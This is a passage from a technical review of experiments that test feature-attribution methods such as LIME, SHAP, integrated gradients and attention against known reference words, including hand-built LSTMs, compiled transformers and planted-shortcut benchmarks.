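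Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending their theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners where a unit switches on or off. But as the smoothed function gets closer to the network, its bends become sharper, so the curvature $M$ and the permitted error grow without limit. They also propose a version of recall for these networks, which takes the coefficients of each linear region as the truth and adds up the recall over all regions. That total gives a region that no real text reaches the same weight as one that contains thousands of texts. It also compares a single list of scores with every region, and when two regions rely on different words, there may be no list that is right for both.

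## Experiments on models that can be read directly

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 and tested it on classifiers whose important words were known. They found that LIME returned more than 90% of those words and concluded that its explanations were faithful to the models. Later experiments changed the number of words, the kind of model or the explainer, and some produced much lower scores.

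### LIME's recall experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They trained classifiers on 1,600 reviews from each set and explained the classifiers' predictions on the other 400. The classifiers were a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, trained so that neither used more than ten features for any review. The features a classifier used for a review were the reference set for that review.

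LIME and three other explainers could each return up to $K = 10$ words. Parzen windows, an older method, builds a smooth approximation of the classifier. The researchers took the ten words with the largest gradients in that approximation. Greedy removal deletes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, and stops when the prediction changes or ten words are gone. The fourth explainer picked ten words at random.

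LIME's average recall over the test reviews was above 90% for both classifiers on both datasets. Greedy removal did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression and much worse on decision trees. Parzen's recall was low overall, which Ribeiro and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many input dimensions.

#### Why greedy removal did badly on trees

Ribeiro and colleagues' explanation is that changing one feature of a tree's input often has no effect on the prediction. For example, the earlier tree tests for "superb" only if "excellent" is missing. If a review of 100 distinct words contains both, the path includes only "excellent", so that word is the reference set. But deleting any single word leaves the prediction unchanged, so greedy removal has to choose arbitrarily among all 100.

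If the deletion method breaks ties at random, it deletes irrelevant words until it happens to delete "excellent" or "superb". Deleting the other then changes the verdict. Within ten deletions, the method finds "excellent" 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a random list. LIME deletes many words at once, so many of its copies of the text lack both words, and it gives each a clearly positive score.

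Greedy removal has another disadvantage, unrelated to trees, because it stops as soon as the prediction changes. In the film review from the start of this report, deleting "superb" is enough to change the prediction, so greedy removal returns only that word, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. A ten-word list that includes all four reference words has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1. Scoring by recall alone therefore favours explainers that return as many words as they are allowed.

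### What 90% recall with ten words leaves open

Ribeiro and colleagues reported only recall. They used the same $K$ throughout, and it was never smaller than the reference set, so even a perfect explanation could have low precision. They left other values of $K$ to future work.

The reference sets were in fact much smaller than ten words. Maas (2020), in *How do you explain that?*, a student report, re-ran the published code and found an average of two to three reference words per review for logistic regression and about 1.5 for trees. Since no review had more than ten, the highest possible mean precision is the average size of the reference set divided by ten. That is 0.2 to 0.3 for logistic regression and about 0.15 for trees. (Maas also noticed that the paper describes an L2 penalty, which doesn't produce sparse models, while the code uses an L1 penalty, which does. The instructions in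 *lime experiments*, a copy of the code, also list an L1 logistic regression.)

Maas also left out precision, since a ten-word explanation can't reach a precision of 1 when the model used fewer than ten words. The omission matters little when comparing LIME with Parzen or random lists, because they all return ten words.

The larger omission is that the experiment ignored how the explainer ranked the words it selected. If a tree used one word of a review, LIME gets perfect recall whether it ranks that word first or tenth. For a review with five or fewer reference words, an explainer with perfect recall when allowed ten words could have any recall from 0 to 1 when allowed five. The experiment also ignored the signs of the scores, so an explainer could have found every word and been wrong about which class each one favoured.

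#### Maas's harder versions

Maas added Kernel SHAP and a third set of reviews, on kitchen products. In the original set-up, SHAP found every reference word of the logistic regressions on all three sets. SHAP and LIME both had a budget of 15,000 samples, so the words LIME missed could be recovered from the model's outputs. Parzen beat LIME on the kitchen reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues had omitted those reviews for lack of space, saying that the results were similar. On trees, LIME had the highest recall, followed by SHAP.

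Maas suggests that SHAP did worse on trees because it assumes that features are independent. That seems unlikely to explain the gap, since LIME also deletes words without regard to which ones occur together.

A weaker penalty then raised the average number of reference words for logistic regression to 9.5 for books, 9.8 for DVDs and 7.1 for kitchen products. If a model used more than ten words of a review, only the ten most important counted. Every explainer's recall fell. SHAP still had the highest recall, but it was no longer perfect, and Parzen's recall on books dropped by more than 20%.

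Maas also scored the order of the words, using normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure from information retrieval that gives a reference word less credit the lower it ranks. Maas applied it to only as many top-ranked words as the model had used, then multiplied the result by recall. On logistic regression, SHAP scored at least 90% and LIME below 80%. On trees, LIME had the best score, 73%.

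Most of the tree reference sets contain only one or two words, so the measure mainly checks whether the first word or two of the explanation are right. LIME's list of ten words almost always included the tree's words, but they were at the top much less often. Part of this loss may come from the reference set. Maas's trees tested more than 200 different words in all. Deleting a word on the path sends the review down another branch, where other words in the review may decide the outcome. Those words affect the tree's output, so LIME is right to score them, but they count as errors because the reference set is taken from the path.

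This fits Lopardo and Garreau's later results on logistic models, where LIME's lists were nearly always right even when they were no longer than those from Anchors. LIME's short lists seem reliable on logistic models and less reliable on trees, at least when they are judged against the words on the tree's path.

Maas also generated tabular data with 50 features, ten of them informative. LIME and SHAP both had a recall above 85% on logistic regression, compared with an average of 20% for ten features picked at random. When 15 of the other features were combinations of the informative ones, Parzen's recall on trees fell below 15%, which is worse than chance.

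*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) tested LIME on artificial data built from a known decision tree and sparse linear models. The tree divides the inputs into regions, and each region has its own linear model. Researchers can therefore distinguish the features that select the region from those that matter within it. However, the known coefficients describe the data, and a classifier trained on the data may have learned something else.

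#### A test that uses the size of the scores

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the signs and sizes of the scores mattered. They marked a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed. A simulated user saw only the explanation, subtracted the scores of the untrustworthy words, and rejected the prediction if this changed the class the explanation predicted. Precision and recall here refer to the predictions the user trusted. On book reviews, LIME's F1 was between 94.5% and 96.7% for four kinds of classifier, including a random forest, which can't be read directly. Parzen's was between 84.0% and 94.3%.

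The paper does not provide a good enough baseline for these numbers. The random explainer scored about 15%, but its simulated user rejected a prediction if even one of the ten listed words was untrustworthy. Ten random words avoid all the untrustworthy ones only about 6% of the time, so that user rejected nearly every prediction. A user who trusted every prediction might have scored very well. For example, if 85% of the predictions were trustworthy, that user's F1 would be 92%.

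Maas repeated this test and penalised explanations whose total initially implied the wrong class. SHAP then scored highest on all three sets of reviews for every kind of model except trees. LIME led again for trees, by 97.3% to 93.9% on books.

### Lists of one to ten words

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, used models that have their own measure of word importance, which they call built-in. They compared the top $k$ words by this measure with the top $k$ from LIME and SHAP, for every $k$ from one to ten, and measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity. The tasks were judging Yelp restaurant reviews, judging single sentences from film reviews (where $k$ went up to five), and detecting fake hotel reviews.

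The experiments used four kinds of model. Linear support vector machines (SVMs) classify by the sign of a weighted sum, and XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The other two were neural networks: an LSTM, which reads a text word by word while updating a memory, and BERT, a pretrained language model. The built-in importance of a word was the absolute value of its weight in the SVM, the average improvement in training loss from splitting on it in XGBoost, and the attention it received in the neural networks, which is the weight a network calculates for a word when combining information from different words.

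Similarity between the lists mostly rose with $k$ on the sentences, rose or stayed level on Yelp, and showed no consistent pattern on the fake reviews. Lai and colleagues had instead expected the lists to agree most for small $k$, because every method ought to find the few most important words.

Chance accounts for some of the rise on the sentences, which averaged 20 tokens. If all 20 are different, two random lists share 5% of their words on average at $k = 1$ and 25% at $k = 5$. If similarity stays level as $k$ grows, agreement beyond chance is falling, so the expected pattern may be partly present. Chance also helps explain why longer texts had less similar lists, since ten words are a smaller share of a long text.

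One Yelp review, for which the paper prints the top ten words, gives an idea of the numbers.

| Model | Words shared by the built-in list and LIME's | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 9 of 10 | 0.82 |
| SVM | 5 of 10 | 0.33 |
| LSTM with attention | 5 of 10 | 0.33 |
| BERT | 1 of 10 | 0.05 |

LIME's precision on this review was only 0.5 for the SVM if the SVM's weights define the reference set, which is surprising because the SVM is a linear model. The SVM's list includes "sauce", "seating" and "park", while LIME's includes "the", "dinner" and "be".

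The set-up made LIME's task harder than necessary. The SVM software returned only a class, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME an output of 0.999 or 0.001 for each copy. Deleting a word from a copy therefore changed the output only if it changed the class. With enough copies, LIME's scores should in theory still put the words in roughly the right signed order. But Lai and colleagues used only 1,000 copies, which makes sampling noise nearly four times as large as with the 15,000 in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. The SVM's weights may also differ from the words' contributions, which LIME estimates.

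The other built-in lists are weaker references. XGBoost's importances describe the whole model, and only restricting them to words in the review makes them specific to one prediction. Researchers disagree about whether attention explains a prediction at all, and there is more than one way to extract it. Lai and colleagues' paper takes BERT's attention from the first token of the text, whereas the *Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance* describes taking it from the last. BERT's list shares only one word with LIME's, but for these reasons the mismatch isn't evidence that LIME was wrong. Lai and colleagues don't treat it as such, because they aimed to find out how much the lists differ, not to establish which is correct.

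LIME and SHAP also agreed least with each other on the neural networks, as the theory would suggest for nonlinear models. For the LSTM, their lists were among the least similar of any pair of methods, though still more similar than random lists.

### Networks that can use only certain features

Researchers can't read a neural network like an SVM, but they can control which features it receives. In *GLEAMS*, Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) trained models on tabular data to use only a known subset of the features, then used explainers to score all the features. Each explainer returned as many features as the subset contained, so $k = m$ and recall equals precision.

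The researchers proposed GLEAMS, which divides the input space into boxes and fits a linear model in each. They compared it with LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots (PDP), which show how a model's average output changes with one feature. The models being explained were XGBoost and a neural network with two hidden layers. The subset had six features for the wine data and ten for the other datasets.

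| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP | PDP | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | XGBoost | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Wine quality | Neural network | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| House sales | XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| House sales | Neural network | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Parkinson's disease | XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Parkinson's disease | Neural network | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

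SHAP was best in five of the six rows. LIME's recall was lower than the 90% from 2016, although the data and models are too different for a direct comparison. Visani and colleagues describe GLEAMS as comparable to LIME but usually slightly worse, which is generous given a gap of 0.05 to 0.36.

The scores look less impressive beside a random baseline. The wine data have 11 features, so picking six at random would give an average recall of 0.55, which is higher than PDP's 0.50. This is odd because a feature the model ignores has a flat partial dependence curve, so a score based on how much the curve varies would be zero for every unused feature. PDP's low recall therefore suggests that its score was based on something else, such as the height of the curve.

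PDP had the lowest recall in every row, but it generally did best on Visani and colleagues' other measure, the rank correlation between a feature's score and the error the model makes when it relies on that feature alone.

This design can identify only one kind of error with certainty. An explainer that returns a feature the model never received is definitely wrong, because that feature can't be important. But the explainer is also penalized for leaving out a feature the model did receive, even though that feature may have had no effect on the particular prediction. XGBoost, for example, may never test a given feature on the paths that one row takes through its trees.

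### Networks built by hand

All these experiments used models that learned from data. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, instead set the parameters of four LSTMs by hand, so that each followed a known procedure and solved its task perfectly. The inputs were strings of symbols:

- The counting task is to decide whether a string has more a's than b's. The network adds to a counter for each a and subtracts for each b.
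- The subsequence task is to decide whether a string contains a then b, b then c, c then d, or d then c, with any number of symbols in between. One network solves it with counters. A second simulates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol.
- The bracket task is to name the next closing bracket. The network keeps a stack of the brackets that are still open.

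Hao knew which symbols should matter in each case. In the string "aacb", for example, the two a's and the b form the required pair, and the c is irrelevant. Five explainers scored the symbols: occlusion (replacing one symbol at a time with zeros), the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs.

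Every method failed on at least some of the networks. Only gradient times input and integrated gradients succeeded completely, and only on the counting task. On that task, the gradient summed over each symbol's input vector was always zero because its entries for a and b cancelled out. On the bracket task, all three gradient methods gave zero everywhere, while LRP correctly highlighted the matching bracket.

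The two subsequence networks make the same decisions on every string, but their explanations differed greatly. The gradient, gradient times input and LRP gave a score only to the last symbol when explaining the automaton's predicted class. On "aacb" they returned only the b, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3.

Hao also repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring symbol from a string until none of the four pairs remained, and measured how much of the string had been deleted. The table shows the average over 100 random strings that each contained at least one pair, and lower is better.

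| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and did little better than chance on the other. In practice nobody knows which kind of procedure a trained network has learned, so Hao recommends being sceptical of such explanations.

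#### How much of this is the explainers' fault

Some of the errors depend on the definition of importance. On the counter network, occlusion gave both a's in "aacb" a score of zero, because deleting one of them leaves the other to form the pair. This is the same problem as with "excellent" and "superb". The zeros are correct if importance is defined by the effect of deletion.

The errors on the automaton have different causes. Occlusion replaced a symbol with zeros, which erased the network's memory of everything before it, as deleting the symbol would not. The main problem for the gradient methods was saturation, the levelling-off described earlier, because the units in Hao's networks are almost fully on or off. When Hao varied the saturation of the counter network, gradient times input eventually gave zero for every symbol. Integrated gradients withstood much more saturation, but its scores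 differed noticeably between three networks whose counters moved in steps that differed by less than 0.001.

LRP had a similar weakness on the counting task. If a string opened with a stretch containing equal numbers of a's and b's, LRP gave that stretch zero, because the counter was then back at zero. With gates 98.2% open, this happened in 0.2% of test strings, but the network was only 90.1% accurate. With gates 99.9% open, accuracy was 100% and LRP gave zero to 22% of these stretches. With gates almost completely open, it gave zero to 99.8% of them.

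The experiment shows that a network can be hard to explain even when it is perfectly accurate and follows a simple procedure. Trained networks may be less saturated than the ones tested here, so the results don't establish how often gradient methods fail in practice.

Hao didn't test LIME or SHAP. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give LIME's scores for "aacb" if each position is a separate feature, deletion removes the symbol from the string, and all altered copies of the string count equally. The output is 1 when the b and at least one a remain. The b then scores 0.7 more than the c, and each a scores 0.2 more than the c. Because LIME uses only the networks' outputs, it would rank the three relevant symbols first for both networks, but it couldn't reveal that one network counts and the other moves between states.

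### Compiled transformers

Building models by hand became easier with software that writes the weights. Most current language models are transformers, which use attention to pass information between tokens. RASP, introduced in 2021, is a programming language for describing computations that transformers can carry out. The compiler in *Tracr* (2023) turns a RASP program into a working transformer. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Tracr's developers argued that compiled models could be used to check whether other tools' explanations are correct, because the program each model runs is known.

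Researchers have used these models mainly to test methods for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses a reference set of the attention components that contribute to the output in four compiled programs, and its method ranked all of them above the other components. This is the same kind of test as LIME's, with components in place of words.

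Not all of these models' programs are suitable for scoring input tokens. One of the four sorts a list, so every token can affect the result. The reference set then contains every token, and any ranking has a precision of 1. Another reverses a list of up to six tokens, and each output position copies one input token. If each output position is explained separately, the reference set has one member, and a random guess on a six-token list is right one time in six. This would be a fair but easy test.

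*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two larger collections, one with 121 RASP programs and another with 86 programs and their compiled transformers. The models in the smaller collection are meant to be more realistic than Tracr's, because training aligns the effects of interventions on the compressed model with those on the original.

The main concern with compiled models is that they may be unrealistic. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that results on Tracr's transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones. Tracr's transformers also tend to have more layers than they need. Their attention is hard, meaning it selects tokens outright instead of weighting them gradually, so gradient methods could have the same problem as on Hao's saturated networks. A gradient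 can pass through the token that attention selected, but it would assign little importance to the tokens that determined the selection.

Trained language models avoid this artificiality, but they have no program that shows which words belong in the reference set. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) took its reference words from an automatic grammar parser and found that explanation quality differed between model families. Because the words each model used were unknown, the paper could not determine whether the explanation methods or the models caused the difference.

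## Experiments with planted words

Planted words can serve as a reference set for a trained network if the training data ensure that the network cannot predict the labels well without them. Sarpong and Commey consider this approach important because it provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which human annotations alone cannot provide.

### Forcing a network to use a word

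Adding a perfectly predictive word to the positive reviews doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. The network could still classify the reviews by words such as "superb" and "dull". An explainer that left out the added word would then lose points for a correct explanation.

Zhou and colleagues prevent this by first flipping labels at random. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original words can then reach an average accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random, so the original words cannot predict them. The researchers then change part of each input to match its new label. If the network's accuracy is clearly above the limit, it must have used those changes.

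A network could beat the limit by luck, but the chance is negligible on a test set of reasonable size. If a network guesses at random on 1,000 texts, the probability that it gets 970 or more right is below $10^{-240}$.

If only positive reviews contain the planted word, a network can recognise negative reviews by its absence, but those reviews contain no reference word for an explainer to find. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every part of the input that any of the changes could affect, whichever class the input belongs to. For text, it is simplest to change the same words in both classes but in different ways.

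Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for skipping these precautions. For a 2020 benchmark, Adebayo and colleagues put dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predicted the animal, and treated the background as the true explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images and found that it was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both. An explanation that highlighted the animal could therefore have been correct. Cutting out the animal doesn't remove its information, because the hole still has the animal's shape.

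Zhou and colleagues also criticise the benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), which was built by pasting objects into photographs of scenes. In one experiment, a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in none of the nine other kinds of scene. The network recognised 97% of the forests with the dog and 78% without it. Although the dog identified the class perfectly, the network had also learned to recognise the forest, which supports Zhou and colleagues' point that a network may only partly use a perfect predictor. The criticism matters less for Yang and Kim's own conclusions, because they claimed only that an object matters more to one network than to another. They trained one network to name the object and a second to name the scene, and expected an explainer to give the object more importance in the first.

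### Articles in beer reviews

For their text experiments, Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They then trained an LSTM with attention, which reached over 97% accuracy. Since only the articles predicted the labels, the network must have used them.

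Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. If attention measured importance, they should have received nearly all of it. In the reviews the paper plots, the articles either didn't stand out or stood out only from the words next to them.

The result is strong evidence against reading attention weights as word importances, but the attention layer may still have used information about the articles. This network processes the whole review in both directions before it calculates attention. By then, the list of numbers at the position of "beer" can already contain information about the "the" before it, so attention to "beer" can pass on that information even though "beer" is the wrong word to highlight.

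A harder version of the data included articles that did not predict the label. Zhou and colleagues split each review at its midpoint and matched the articles in only one half to the label. In the other half, they changed all the articles to one randomly chosen article. They trained 11 networks on each version, and every network's accuracy was above 97%. The table shows the average share of attention on each kind of article, with its share of the words in brackets.

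| Articles that predict the label | Attention on predictive articles | Attention on other articles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% (7.9%) | none present |
| First half only | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) |
| Second half only | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) |

When only the second half was predictive, the useless articles received slightly more attention than the useful ones. The 15.9% average in the row above is also misleading, because its standard deviation across runs was 25.7%. One network with about 93% of its attention on the predictive articles and ten with about 8% would produce roughly these figures. Zhou and colleagues did see one network attend only to the predictive articles, but the pattern did not persist when they trained more networks. Researchers who trained only one network could have reached the opposite conclusion about attention.

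### Models that select their words

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which have two parts. A selector picks some of the words, and a classifier sees only those words, so the selection is an explanation that the prediction depends on. They trained two versions of the selector, one with reinforcement learning and one with a continuous approximation of the yes-or-no choice for each word.

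They selected between 7% and 15% of the words, at five levels. Because articles made up 7.9% of the words, even a perfect selector has the following limits over the whole dataset.

| Share of words selected | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 9% | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 11% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 13% | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Selecting words at random would give a precision of about 0.08 at every level and a recall equal to the share selected. All but one of the trained models came close to the limits on both measures. When 15% of the words are selected, a precision of about 0.5 is close to the limit.

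The limits are lower if the selector must take the same share of every review. Suppose one 100-word review contains 4 articles, another of the same length contains 12, and the selector takes 8% of the words. If it can choose freely across both reviews, it can select all 16 articles. If it must take eight words from each, it can find only 12, so its precision and recall are both at most 0.75. Zhou and colleagues controlled the average share over groups of reviews rather than the share of each review, so their models could exceed the stricter limit.

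The exception was the continuous version at the lowest level, which tended to select the first few words of a review, whatever they were. Its classifier was still more than 97% accurate, because the opening words usually included an article and one article is enough to reveal the label.

One weakness of the reference set is that its words are redundant. A 125-word review has about ten articles, all carrying the same information. A selector that returned only one would give the classifier everything it needed, yet its recall would be about 0.1. The accuracy test shows that a network used some of the articles, but not that it used all of them. Low precision is clearer evidence of a problem than low recall, because words outside the reference set cannot help predict the label. Zhou and colleagues treat finding at least one article as necessary and finding all of them as desirable.

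The models had more trouble with the two-halves data. At selection levels from 3% to 9%, they picked almost only articles, but the selector trained with reinforcement learning often took articles from the wrong half, so its precision was well below the maximum. Picking articles without regard to the half would give a precision of about 0.5. Zhou and colleagues consider these errors more misleading than other wrong words, since a reader would conclude that the useless articles affected the prediction. They suggest that the known difficulty of training with reinforcement learning may be the cause.

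### Shortcuts in part of the data

The networks in those experiments had nothing to learn except the articles. Bastings and colleagues wanted networks that also did an ordinary task, so they left the original labels alone and added artificial examples. To make one, they copied a text, inserted special tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, and set the label by a rule. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger. The rule took one of three forms:

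- Single token: the token #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the class.

For the two-token rules, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels. The network was therefore trained on some examples in which a special token had no effect on the label.

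They applied each rule to three datasets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full reviews), and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They trained an LSTM and a BERT for each combination of rule and dataset.

Two tests checked that the networks had learned the rules. On new texts that all followed the rule, accuracy was at least 99.7%. Networks trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. Planting the rules lowered average accuracy on the ordinary task by at most 0.6 percentage points.

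The explainers returned one token for the first rule and two for the others, so precision and recall are equal. The table gives the scores for the full film reviews, where a random ranking scores no more than 0.01. Integrated gradients used a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 copies of each text.

| Explainer | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
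|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The L2 length of the gradient was the best method for BERT, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. Its lowest precision was the 0.87 in the table, where the planted tokens had a mean rank of 2, so a token that missed the top two was usually just below them. On the LSTM, it found only about half the tokens of the two-token rules. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer unchanged.

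A perfect score on the simplest rule is a poor predictor of scores on the others. On the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for single tokens in all three datasets, but only 0.35 for the token in context on the full reviews. A benchmark with only single-token rules would not have shown this drop.

#### Settings that change the result

Changing the baseline for integrated gradients mattered more than switching between some methods. On BERT, with single tokens in full reviews, precision was 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 rarely changed anything. LIME did better with more copies of the text. For single tokens in the Wikipedia comments, its precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000.

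Averaging the entries of the gradient, instead of taking its length, gave poor results on BERT, with precision between 0.34 and 0.46. In full reviews with a single planted token, this method put the token either at the top of the ranking or close to the bottom. It ranked the token first 41% of the time, but the mean rank was 132, compared with 120 for a random ranking. The token's average rank in the other 59% of reviews must have been about 223, out of about 240 tokens.

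This pattern suggests that the method detected the token but often gave it a large negative score. The entries of an embedding have no common direction, so the sign of their average means little. Sorting by absolute value would probably have recovered many of the missing tokens. Bastings and colleagues mention that another team used this averaging and found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time. They blame the averaging, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their own precision with it on SST2 was above 0.4.

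Ranking words by signed score may also have lowered LIME's results. On the full reviews with a token in context, LIME's precision for BERT was 0.77 and the planted tokens had a mean rank of 97. At most 46% of the texts can have had a token missing from the top two, so the mean rank in those texts was at least 208. A token with a score near zero would fall near the middle of the list on average, but these tokens were near the bottom, where a signed ranking puts words that count against the predicted class.

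#### Two methods with similar precision

On the Wikipedia comments with an ordered pair, the gradient's length had a precision of 0.56 for the LSTM, and the gradient's average had 0.60. Both methods found slightly more than one of the two planted tokens on average. But to see both tokens, a reader would have had to go through an average of 13 tokens with the gradient's length and 21 with its average.

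The two measures conflicted more sharply when single tokens were planted in the same comments. The gradient's length ranked the planted token first in 37% of texts and the gradient's average in 59%, but the token's mean rank was 2 by length and 6 by average. When the length didn't rank the token first, it usually ranked it second or third. Someone who reads the top five words would therefore do better with the length, despite its lower precision at $k = 1$.

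### What the accuracy tests prove

The two tests of Bastings and colleagues show that the networks relied on planted tokens, but not that they relied on both tokens of a two-token rule. Every text in the test set for the token in context contained both tokens, so a network that ignored the third token and looked only at #0 or #1 would also have scored 100%. The ordinary texts with one inserted token discouraged this during training, but a network could have misclassified them and still passed both tests. A third test set, with #0 or #1 but not the third token, would show whether the networks relied on both.

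The gap matters because a correct explanation of a network that used only one of the two tokens would have a precision of 0.50. The gradient's length had a precision between 0.50 and 0.56 for the LSTM on all six combinations with two-token rules. The gradient may have missed a token, or the LSTM may have depended mainly on one. Other explainers found more of the tokens on the same networks, with integrated gradients reaching a precision of 0.95 on the comments, which makes the second possibility less likely there.

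Showing that a network relies only on the planted words requires a separate argument. With random labels, Zhou and colleagues can show that the planted words account for all of the network's accuracy above chance. If the labels keep some connection to the original text, the planted words' share can be smaller. For a perfectly accurate network, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the planted words' Shapley value must be at least $1.5 - r$ of the total, where $r$ is the fraction of labels preserved. This is 0.7 when 80% of the labels are preserved. The calculation treats the planted and original parts of the input as the players and accuracy as the payoff.

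But accuracy depends only on the predicted classes. In a network with random labels, the probability could fall from 0.99 to 0.95 when a text contains "superb", without the network getting any more texts wrong. An explainer would then be right to give "superb" a small score. Precision for a short list avoids most of this problem, because the planted words only need to matter more than the other words.

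Bastings and colleagues' networks had also learned to predict labels from the rest of the review. When that text agrees with the planted label, deleting the planted token may leave the prediction unchanged, as with "excellent" and "superb" earlier. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with planted labels that always contradicted the text. The results were very similar, so this redundancy doesn't explain the low scores.

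The results may not carry over to natural cues. The special tokens never occur in ordinary language, predict the label perfectly and appear at random positions. A natural shortcut, such as a rating of "3 out of 10", consists of several common words and predicts the label only most of the time. The best explainer differed between BERT and the LSTM, so it may well differ for another kind of cue too. Each result also comes from a single trained network, and the attention experiments show how much networks trained on the same data can differ.

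Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining their real model, developers train a version that is certain to use a known feature and check that the explainer finds it. This avoids much of the problem, and the planted feature can resemble whatever the developers are worried about.

### Planted patterns and deletion tests

Planted features also let researchers check the deletion tests they use when they have no reference set. Baer and colleagues did this with artificial time series. Each series had 150 points of random noise plus one pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random position. In four datasets the pattern was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. The researchers trained two kinds of network and explained them with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

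They scored each explanation by the area under its precision-recall curve, rescaled so that a random ranking gets about zero. For a second measure, they deleted the highest-scoring points first, then separately the lowest-scoring points first, and compared how far the predicted probability fell.

The two scores often ranked the classes differently. Explanations for class 1 scored better on precision and recall in seven of the eight datasets, while those for class 0 scored better on deletion in six. Across individual series, the average rank correlation between the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

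The conflict was large for gradients on one of the networks, a ResNet. The rescaled area was 0.26 for short waves and 0.36 for long ones. But when the researchers replaced deleted values with zeros, the deletion score was 0.68 for short waves and −0.02 for long ones. The network may have assigned damaged series to the long-wave class whatever they had contained. If so, deleting points could hardly change the prediction for a long wave, even if the explanation was right.

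The reference set is also flawed, because Baer and colleagues count every point of the pattern as important, though they acknowledge that a network may need only part of it. A network could tell a long raised stretch from a short one by looking only at where it starts and ends. If it did, an explanation that highlighted only those edges would be correct but score badly. Integrated gradients scored −0.10 on the long stretches for both networks, which is worse than chance, even though both networks classified every test series correctly.

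A short wave differs from a long one by stopping earlier, so the evidence for the short class also includes the absence of a wave at the points after it ends. The reference set excludes those points, but Zhou and colleagues' rule would include them because the longer pattern could have covered them. This could explain some of the lower scores for class 0 in the length experiments, but not in the experiments where only the height differed.

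The study therefore shows that deletion scores and precision-recall scores are not interchangeable, but it does not show that the precision-recall scores were right whenever the two disagreed.

### Actors' names in film reviews

Later experiments used language models and more natural cues. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) objected that earlier studies covered only extreme shortcuts. They replaced actors' names in film reviews so that one name appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews.

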